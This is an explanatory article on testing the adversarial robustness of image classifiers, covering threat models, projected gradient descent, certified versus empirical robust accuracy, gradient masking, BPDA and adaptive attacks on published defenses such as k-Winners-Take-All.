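# Testing the robustness of image classifiers with adaptive attacks and several datasets

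## Threat models, robust accuracy and what an attack can prove

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. The best networks make few mistakes on ordinary test pictures. But researchers have known since about 2013 that they can make such a network give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A classifier is robust to the extent that its right answers stay right under every small alteration of an agreed kind.

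Random testing is a poor way to measure robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, and a deliberate search is much more likely to find it. Testers therefore attack the classifier by searching for adversarial examples, and report the share of pictures it still classifies correctly. A low figure shows that the classifier is not robust, but a high one is harder to interpret, because the search may have failed for reasons unrelated to the classifier's strength. The 2019 paper notes that most papers proposing a defense (a method for making a classifier robust) had soon turned out to be wrong. Concluding that a model is robust because the attacks tried on it failed requires further assumptions, and a robustness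 figure is only as reliable as those assumptions.

Most of the evidence comes from four labeled image datasets. MNIST contains small grayscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, deer and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes. ImageNet, in its usual version, contains more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

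### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, because an attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

Attacks are usually untargeted, meaning they succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, such as "truck" for a picture of a deer, which is harder in principle.

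For the limits on what the attacker may change, let $x$ be a picture, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be its correct class. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, a list of the same length. The result $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if the classifier's top class for it differs from $y$ and if $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the subscript $p$ names the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. Four norms are common:

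- $\ell_0$ counts how many numbers change, by whatever amount.
- $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes.
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change.

The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors). For this dataset, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses budgets of 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. The $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 numbers, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Changing every number by the full 8 levels gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. The $\ell_2$ budget lets the attacker change a single number by 127 levels, about sixteen times what the $\ell_\infty$ budget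 permits. Neither set of permitted pictures contains the other, so robust accuracy measured under one norm can't be used as the robust accuracy under the other.

Researchers choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that the true class should stay the same, and the usual values differ by dataset. Robust accuracy stops being meaningful when $\varepsilon$ is too large. An attacker who may change every pixel value by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform gray, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, which cannot be right and was the result of a weak attack.

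Budgets of this kind are a simplification, because a real attacker may rotate a picture or put a sticker on the object, and neither change is small in any of the four norms. Carlini and colleagues defend the simplification because it makes robustness well defined. They add that a model that fails against such tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too, though resisting tiny changes doesn't imply that it will resist realistic ones.

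A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attack may use everything about the model and its defense, including the architecture, weights and gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or transfers adversarial examples made on another model. A black-box attacker may see a probability for each class or just the winning label, and may have many queries or few. Evaluations of defenses normally assume white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows the system. A practical reason is that robustness against every white-box attack implies robustness against every black-box attack under the same budget, but not vice versa.

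### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

$L$ is the loss, which grows as the classifier gives the correct class $y$ less probability. It is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. The attack keeps the trained weights $\theta$ fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each number in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every number moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. That suits $\ell_\infty$, which limits each number separately. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ then returns the result to the permitted set $S$ around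 the original picture.

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each brightness value to its permitted range. For example, if an original brightness value is 100 and the budget is 8 levels, the permitted range is 92 to 108. If the attack has reached 107 and the gradient is positive, a step of 2 leads to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. A similar clip keeps the picture within valid brightness values. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attack steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds the budget.

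The attack usually starts from a random point in the permitted set, and a tester can restart it from several. Its predecessor, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original picture.

A more thorough attack can lower the measured accuracy of the same network. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of the clean test pictures correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Their MNIST network classified 93.2% correctly against 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

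Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to build the defense. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low on the worst permitted version of each training picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each batch of pictures, the trainer runs PGD on every picture against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed pictures. This is slow, because every weight update needs a whole attack first. It also doesn't guarantee robustness, since PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Even so, Croce and Hein, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), counted it among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

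### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

For a single picture, robustness has a yes-or-no answer. Either the permitted set contains a version that the classifier gets wrong, or it does not. True robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which it does not:

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathbf{1}\left[\text{class}(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

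$\Delta$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and the bracket equals 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is 0 if the classifier is wrong for at least one perturbation in $\Delta$. An image that it gets wrong without an attack also scores 0, because $\Delta$ includes the zero perturbation.

Nobody can compute this number by trying every permitted version of each picture. With a budget of 8 levels each way, a brightness value can take 17 settings, so a CIFAR-10 picture has about $17^{3072}$ permitted versions, a count about 3,780 digits long. Exact solvers are more efficient than trying every version, but they do not scale to large networks. Croce and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

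When an attack finds an adversarial example, the tester can quickly check whether the perturbation is within the budget and whether the defended classifier gets the picture wrong. If both hold, the classifier is not robust on that picture, however the attack found the example. If the attack finds nothing, an adversarial example may still exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore never lower than true robust accuracy, and it is higher by exactly the share of pictures whose adversarial examples the attack missed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the resulting asymmetry, in which one working attack refutes a claim of robustness but the defender has to show that no attack can work.

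An attack looks for a change that fools the classifier, whereas a proof tries to show that none exists. Interval bound propagation, the simplest proof method to describe, starts with the permitted range of every number in the picture and computes, layer by layer, a range containing every value that each unit of the network could take. At the last layer, this gives a guaranteed minimum for the correct class's lead over each other class. If all these minimums are positive, no permitted change can alter the answer, and the picture counts as certified. If any is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the computed ranges are often too wide. For example, if two units both copy the same brightness value, which lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1.

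Certified accuracy, the share of test pictures with a proof of robustness, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and can be very loose. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied three proof methods to a small MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. Interval bounds certified 89.32% of the pictures, CROWN certified 34.74%, and the convex adversarial polytope certified 2.23%. CROWN and the polytope usually give tighter bounds than intervals, but this network was trained with interval bounds. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect the proof method and leave the network's actual robustness unknown.

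When the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy nearly meet, the true value is known for practical purposes. One example is a network from Zhang and colleagues in the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that is, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. The network provably classifies 32.24% of the test pictures correctly under any perturbation of up to 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. Under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, it classifies 32.64% correctly. Its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which differ by 0.40 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test pictures. The 200-step PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues ran had left 34.29%, so AutoAttack closed most of the gap.

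That certainty comes with low accuracy on clean pictures, of which the network gets only 44.73% right. The same table lists the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues with 87.14% on clean pictures and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so it does about as well under attack as the certified network does on clean pictures. But 44.04% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, with no proven lower bound, and the same is true of most entries on the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues chose to measure only upper bounds because certified lower bounds tend to fall far below the true robust accuracy when a network wasn't trained for certification.

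A proof of robustness holds only for particular images. It might establish that one photograph of a deer has no adversarial example within 8/255, but that implies nothing about another photograph of a deer. Carlini and colleagues contrast this with proofs in cryptography, which cover every input.

### Several attacks on the same pictures

Testers seldom stop at one attack, and then they have to combine the results. One way is to report the most successful attack. Another is to count a picture as lost if any attack breaks it. The figures can differ widely. Take ten pictures, all correctly classified before the attack:

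| Attack | Pictures it breaks | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| C | 6, 7, 8 | 70% |
| Any of the three | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The best single attack leaves 60%. Picture by picture, only numbers 9 and 10 survive everything, which makes 20%. The lower figure is the right one. For each of the eight broken pictures the tester holds an adversarial example in hand, and the definition of robust accuracy does not ask that the same procedure produce them all. A white-box attacker can run A, B and C on a private copy of the model and use whichever result works. In symbols, with $s_a(x)=1$ if picture $x$ survives attack $a$ and 0 otherwise,

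$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a s_a(x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x s_a(x)$$

The left side is the per-image worst case and the right side is the best single attack. Both are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the left is at least as tight. An extra attack can only lower the left side or leave it unchanged, so a weak attack at worst wastes computing time. Averaging over attacks is a mistake. It would give 63% here, and each useless attack added would raise that figure.

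Real attacks overlap far more than A, B and C. Carlini and colleagues say that the best single attack often comes very close to the per-image worst case, and Croce and Hein's measurements mostly agree. On one well-known CIFAR-10 model, the best of their four attacks left a robust accuracy of 59.54%, and all four together left 59.53%. The exceptions are among the weaker defenses. On a network trained with Bilateral Adversarial Training, a 2019 defense, the four attacks left 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%. Together they left 29.35%, which is 1.84 points, or 184 images, below the best single attack. The defense's own paper had reported 58.6%.

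### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different robust accuracy. If a share $p$ of $n$ pictures survives the attack, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near 50%, this is 3.1 points either way with 1,000 pictures and 1 point with 10,000. Small samples are common because strong attacks are slow. Croce and Hein used whole test sets for most models but 1,000 pictures for ImageNet, so their 27.6% for one ImageNet model has a margin of about 2.8 points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on 1,024 pictures, which gives a margin of about 3 points near 50%. When two models are tested on separate samples of 1,000, the margin for the difference between them is about 4.4 points.

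This margin covers the uncertainty in generalizing from the tested pictures to new ones of the same kind. It does not apply to a gap between two attacks on the same pictures. Suppose the classifier still labels 520 of 1,000 pictures correctly under one attack and 500 under a second. The 2-point gap is smaller than the 3.1-point margin, but it is not noise, because the second attack found adversarial examples, which anyone can check, for at least 20 pictures on which the first attack failed. The first evaluation was therefore too high by at least 2 points on these 1,000 pictures. Even as an estimate for new pictures, the gap is more precise than the 3.1-point margin suggests, because both attacks were run on the same sample. If the second attack succeeded on every picture that the first did and on 20 more, the margin on the difference is about 0.9 points.

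The verifiably trained network's robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set is known to within 0.4 points, and more attacks could narrow that range. Its robust accuracy on new images of the same kind is uncertain by about 0.9 points either way, which only testing on more images could reduce.

### What the inference from failed attacks requires

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of clean pictures right and 60% under attack. Call a picture vulnerable if the classifier gets it right when clean but some permitted change would spoil the answer, and let $s$ be the share of vulnerable pictures for which the attack finds such a change. With clean accuracy $C$ and accuracy under attack $A$, the true robust accuracy is

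$$R = \frac{A-(1-s)\,C}{s}$$

$R$ is 60% if the attack finds every vulnerable picture, 50% if it finds three quarters of them, 30% if it finds half, and zero if it finds a third. Accuracy under attack is 60% in all of these cases, so we cannot determine $R$ from the attack's output alone.

We usually don't know $s$, but for the certified network the bounds determine it almost exactly. Between 12.09% and 12.49% of the test images are vulnerable. The 200-step PGD attack broke 10.44% of the test images, so it found roughly 84% to 86% of the vulnerable ones, while AutoAttack found at least 96.8% of them. This result is reassuring about AutoAttack on a small five-layer network whose training made it easy to analyze, but it is weak evidence about a large network with a new kind of defense.

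Mądry and colleagues gave the best early argument that PGD would find a perturbation if one existed. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they conceded that isolated, much higher peaks in the loss could exist where gradient methods would not find them. A search that got stuck at the same poor level from every start would also produce this clustering. Croce and Hein blame PGD's fixed step size for some of its failures. They found that the loss soon stops rising at most step sizes, so running many iterations does not prove that an attack is strong.

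**The attack's objective should match failure of the complete defense.** PGD maximizes a loss, but a higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer, even for a network with no added parts. For example, with three classes, one permitted point might give the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each, so the answer is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. Another point might give the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50, so the answer is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. Maximizing cross-entropy would favor the first point, where the attack fails. Maximizing the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score avoids this, because that margin is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. Many defenses add other parts, such as a filter that cleans the picture or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The objective has to cover those parts too, or the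 attack will not be optimizing for failure of the whole defense.

An evaluation needs varied attacks because any single method has blind spots that are hard to predict. In Croce and Hein's tests, a network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy against a PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% against a targeted variant with another loss. A network by Chan and colleagues fell to 2.06% against the cross-entropy variant but kept 58.13% against FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Tests with cross-entropy alone would have ranked Pang's network far above Chan's, though neither was meaningfully robust. A long list of attacks adds little if they are nearly the same. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the basic iterative method, which differs from PGD in little more than the random start.

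**The datasets, norms and budgets tested cover the claim.** Search, objective and variety bring the measured figure close to the true one for a particular test, but the defender's claim may go beyond that test. "Robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$" needs only that one test, and an adversarial example that exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit does not refute it. "This method makes classifiers robust" needs tests across many more datasets, norms and budgets. Athalye and colleagues note that training on $\ell_\infty$ examples alone gives only limited robustness under other distance metrics. Neither a stronger attack nor a proof at the same settings widens the coverage. For example, a certificate for 8/255 does not establish robustness at 9/255.

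## Gradient masking and why it makes attacks fail

PGD uses the loss gradient to choose each step. If the gradient is zero, undefined or points in a useless direction, the attack usually ends with the classifier still right, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget and another search could find them. Gradient masking is a property of a model that makes its gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples. A robust classifier has few adversarial examples within the budget, but its accuracy under PGD can be the same as that of a model with masked gradients.

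For example, suppose a defense tries to remove small perturbations by rounding every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. Values of 98, 99, 101 and 103 all become 96. Since a tiny change to the picture doesn't change the classifier's input, the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. But if an attacker raises a value from 99 to 105, it rounds to 112 instead of 96, so a change of 6 levels in the picture becomes a change of 16 levels in the classifier's input. The rounding has therefore removed the gradient while enlarging some of the attacker's changes.

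### Three kinds of masking

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defense's design, and they distinguish three kinds. One kind is shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because the defense contains a non-differentiable step, such as rounding, or because of numerical error.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defense makes random choices each time it classifies an image. The gradient from one run reflects only that run's random choices, which change in the next run. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging gradients over many runs.

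Vanishing or exploding gradients typically come from defenses that run a network many times in a row, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all these stages. If each of 200 stages halves the gradient, the product is about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD in $\ell_\infty$ uses only the gradient's sign, so it can work with a very small gradient but not with zero. If each stage doubled the gradient instead, the product would be too large to represent in 32-bit arithmetic.

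### The audit of ICLR 2018 defenses

To see how common masking was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the defenses relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly under each paper's own threat model.

| Defense | What it does | Masking | Dataset | Accuracy left |
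|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the picture or rebuilds it from clean patches, among other changes | Shattered, partly stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags pictures by their distance from their neighbors | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
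| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Rescales the picture and adds a border at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more probable one nearby | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a similar output of an image generator | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |

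Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with the closest output it can find from its generator. They found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect search would leave these pictures unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel them, but the real search is imperfect and alters them. A second attack then succeeded on 45% of pictures. The defense's success on the other 55% therefore depends on a flaw in its search, which is a poor reason to trust it.

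The two defenses without gradient masking both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and a variant kept 15% at 0.015. The audit's attacks could not reduce either defense's accuracy below the level claimed in its paper. Nine papers from one conference can't establish how common masking is among defenses in general, but all nine had passed peer review, and their authors had already tried to attack their own defenses.

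### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Many of these defenses put a filter $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so the complete defense computes $f(g(x))$. The filter removes noise and otherwise leaves the picture much as it was, so $g(x) \approx x$. Athalye and colleagues exploited this with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has a derivative of 1, and they used that in place of the filter's missing derivative. One step of the attack goes as follows:

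1. Pass the current picture $x^t$ through the real filter to get $g(x^t)$.
2. Pass $g(x^t)$ through the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $g(x^t)$. This is routine, because the classifier itself is differentiable.
4. Treat the result as the gradient at $x^t$, take a PGD step from $x^t$ and project back into the permitted set.

In symbols, the approximation at a picture $\hat{x}$ is

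$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In the rounding example, the attack starts at 99 and the filter returns 96. Suppose the classifier's loss rises with brightness at 96. The attack steps to 101, 103 and 105, even though the true gradient is zero at 99 and at each of these values. The filter still returns 96 for 101 and 103, but it returns 112 for 105, which moves the classifier's input in the direction the attacker wanted.

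BPDA also works on a layer in the middle of a network if the attacker has a smooth function that approximates the layer. The attacker uses this function only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, one attack failed completely and another became many times less effective, presumably because they were then attacking a classifier that differed from the real one. Even when BPDA is done properly, individual steps are slightly wrong, so it often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD.

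BPDA was effective against thermometer encoding, which compares a brightness value with a series of thresholds, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The attack replaced each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp on the backward pass. Without adversarial training, accuracy was 50% in the defense's original evaluation at a budget of 0.031, and BPDA reduced it to 1% at about half that budget. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. That training had used examples from the defense paper's own weak attack, which did not prepare the network for a stronger one.

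BPDA has also reduced the accuracy of more recent defenses. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds a sparsifying operator to an adversarially trained network. On RobustBench, the best MeanSparse entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the network it builds on. BPDA lowers the MeanSparse score to 73.10%, slightly below the AutoAttack score of the original network.

A filter does not always mask gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) compares image-compression models that clean a picture before classification. One model, Hyperprior, did well when the attacker computed gradients through it but failed against black-box attacks and against BPDA with a separate neural network as the smooth substitute. Against another, CRDR in its high-realism setting, PGD on the true gradients was the best attack or close to it, so the defense did not rely on masking alone. At the larger budget of 16/255,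 the substitute sometimes worked better than the true gradients, which suggests some masking there too.

### Masking by numerical accident

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defenses, including one that combined several networks using error-correcting codes. That defense's code in effect ended by computing $\log(\exp(y))$. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the result is $y$ and the derivative is 1 everywhere.

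A computer calculates the derivative of $\log(\exp(y))$ by multiplying two parts, $1/\exp(y)$ for the logarithm and $\exp(y)$ for the exponential. If $y = -110$, then $\exp(y)$ is about $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The first part becomes infinite and the second is zero, so the computed gradient is undefined, even though $\log(\exp(y))$ equals $y$ and its true derivative is 1.

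The defense had a reported accuracy of 57% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Tramèr and colleagues suspected masking because the reported accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture the same gray. They removed the unstable operations from the attack's calculation and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, which lowered the accuracy to below 20%. They then got it below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class.

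Gradient masking can also occur in ordinary networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in standard classifiers trained on two-class voting datasets. The trained networks often gave one class a probability that the computer rounded to exactly 1. The paper attributes the zero gradients to this limited numerical precision, and a modified loss overcame them.

### k-Winners-Take-All

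Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, masked gradients on purpose. They wanted a network "whose adversarial examples are evasive rather than eliminated." Most image classifiers apply a function called ReLU after each layer, which sets negative values to zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with k-Winners-Take-All, or k-WTA, which keeps the $k$ largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

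$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } \mathbf{y} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The number $k$ is a fixed share of the layer's size. The version that Tramèr and colleagues later attacked kept one value in ten.

This rule makes the network's output jump. If a layer has the values 5.00, 3.01, 3.00 and 1.00, and $k$ is 2, the rule passes on 5.00, 3.01, 0 and 0. If the second value drops by 0.02, the rule passes on 5.00, 0, 3.00 and 0. Two of the numbers passed on have changed by about 3, which may change the set of winners in the next layer. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a layer with random weights, the change needed to alter the set of winners shrinks as the layer gets wider. They also gave a theoretical argument that jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the picture changes, which would explain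 why the network still trains normally.

They expected BPDA to fail because they knew of no smooth function that resembled a k-WTA network. Any approximation would have to replace every layer, and the errors would build up.

Their experiments seemed to confirm that the defense worked, but the white-box attacks all used local gradients, so their agreement was weak evidence. On CIFAR-10, a network with the defense but no adversarial training kept 13.1% accuracy under the strongest attack, while the same network with ReLU kept 0%. With adversarial training, the ReLU network kept 43.6%. The claimed figure for the defense was 50.0% according to Tramèr and colleagues, but 50.7% in the 2019 version of the paper. PGD ran for 40 steps and the other white-box attacks for about 20.

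Tramèr and colleagues first extended PGD to 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival along a random direction from a clean picture. The margin alternated between short, almost flat stretches and sudden jumps. The plot covered changes to the picture of at most 0.1%, whereas Xiao and colleagues' PGD moved each brightness value by 0.3% of its range at every step. A single step therefore probably crossed several jumps, so the gradient at its start was a poor guide to the loss at its end. On a smoother network, 40 steps often bring PGD close to its final result. On this network, the 40-step attack tried 40 more or less arbitrary points, from only one start per picture.

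Their successful attack looked at the slope over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, it averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations $\delta$ of the current picture, drawn in opposite pairs from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255:

$$g(x) \propto \sum_{j=1}^{10{,}000}\left[\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_j),y) + \nabla_x L(f(x-\delta_j),y)\right]$$

Averaging smooths out the local irregularities and leaves the general direction in which the loss rises. At a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the plain network's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained network's to 0.16%. The original attacks had therefore found adversarial examples for little more than a third of the pictures on which the adversarially trained network was vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether a smooth substitute for k-WTA exists, since their attack did not need one.

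The averaged attack computes two million gradients per picture, compared with 40 for the original PGD. Athalye and colleagues argue that an evaluation should not count a longer attack time as robustness. If an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one, the classifier still gets it wrong.

The 0.16% also means that k-WTA made the adversarial training ineffective. Because k-WTA masked the gradients, PGD could not find strong adversarial examples during training, so the network learned to resist only weak ones.

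RobustBench lists a different k-WTA model, a DenseNet-121, with 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The lowest known figure for this model is 7.40%, from one run of a PGD variant and 30 restarts of Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs. AutoAttack therefore overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least 11.1 percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues measured the 0.16% on another network, so it does not conflict with the 7.40%.

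### Attackers who have no gradients

In practice, a company can keep its classifier's weights secret, which already hides the gradients from most real attackers. Masking then helps only if it makes searches without gradients harder, and there is no general reason why it should.

Some black-box attacks estimate a slope by comparing the model's scores for slightly different pictures. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a network that rounds its final scores very finely. The gradient is zero or undefined everywhere, but two pictures a small distance apart still get different scores, and the attacker can estimate the slope from the difference. If coarser rounding defeats this method, the attacker can use a decision-based attack, which needs only the winning class. It can start from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and move it toward the original while keeping the answer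 wrong. According to Tramèr and colleagues, decision-based attacks can do as well as gradient attacks if they run until they converge. They may need many queries, so a query limit is an obstacle, but a company can impose one without masking gradients.

An attacker can also build a substitute model. Mahmood, van Dijk, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defenses this way on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The attacker queried the defense to label training pictures, trained the substitute on those labels, made adversarial examples against it and tried them on the defense. On each dataset, seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy by less than 25 points over an undefended network. In almost all cases, including tests where the attacker had only 1% of the training data, k-WTA did about as well as no defense or slightly worse.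 The largest gain on CIFAR-10, 66.7 points, came from a defense that rejects a picture when several classifiers disagree, but this defense lowered clean accuracy by 17 points.

Mahmood and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness does not automatically carry over to black-box attacks. This is true when robustness is measured with the white-box attacks that papers usually run. But a model that resisted every possible white-box attack would also resist black-box attacks, since an attacker who has the weights can still use black-box methods. Masked models resist only a few attacks that follow gradients.

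Transfer attacks alone are often a weak test of robustness. Xiao and colleagues adversarially trained two k-WTA networks separately and used examples made on one to attack the other. The attacked network kept 67.2% accuracy, whereas the averaged-gradient attack later reduced a network of the same kind to 0.16%. One likely reason is that the network used to make the examples also had masked gradients, so PGD would have struggled to find strong ones. Tramèr and colleagues add that networks with the same architecture can differ greatly inside when trained from different starting weights. They estimate that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so transfer usually can't refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

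A transfer attack, which uses adversarial examples made on a substitute model, works much better when the substitute is nearly identical to the target. RobustBench includes an example, a 2021 defense that adds a neural differential equation block to an existing robust network. Under AutoAttack, the combined network's accuracy was 71.28%, compared with 66.58% for the original. Adding adversarial examples made on the original network lowered the combined network's accuracy to 64.20%, below that of the original.

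## What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, after that defense has been fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. The averaged-gradient attack on k-Winners-Take-All was adaptive because Tramèr and colleagues chose it after plotting how that network's scores jumped. The algorithm doesn't have to be new. Ordinary PGD can be part of an adaptive attack if the tester has studied the defense and chosen a loss to suit it.

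### Access, effort and borrowed attacks

An attack is adaptive if the tester designs or chooses it in response to the defense, whatever access to the model it requires. Standard PGD run on a defended network is a white-box attack because it uses the weights and gradients, but it isn't adaptive, because the tester could have written it before the defense existed. An attack that uses only the model's outputs can be adaptive if the tester picks it because the defense has made the gradients useless.

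Running an attack for longer does not make it adaptive either. Running PGD for ten times as long did not reliably break k-Winners-Take-All. Ensemble Diversity, though, is a borderline case. This 2019 defense trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, and it had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a small $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method that should stop a gradient attack. The original evaluation had run PGD for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. They then added the Brendel and Bethge attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers toward the original image. This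 lowered accuracy to 5%, and a few repeats lowered it to 0%.

Most of this was tuning, but it was based on a close reading of the defense paper. For example, the basic iterative method tended to beat PGD in the original evaluation. The two attacks differ only in their starting point, so this result suggested that neither had converged.

A borrowed attack is harder to spot because it was designed for a specific defense, though a different one. ME-Net, another 2019 defense, drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture before classifying it. The ME-Net paper tested it with BPDA, an attack that had broken similar filters. BPDA was a sensible way to handle the non-differentiable reconstruction, but each step of the attack used the gradient from a single random choice of pixels, and restarting the attack several times did not fix that. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reused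 an attack that had worked on an earlier defense without asking what had to change for the new one.

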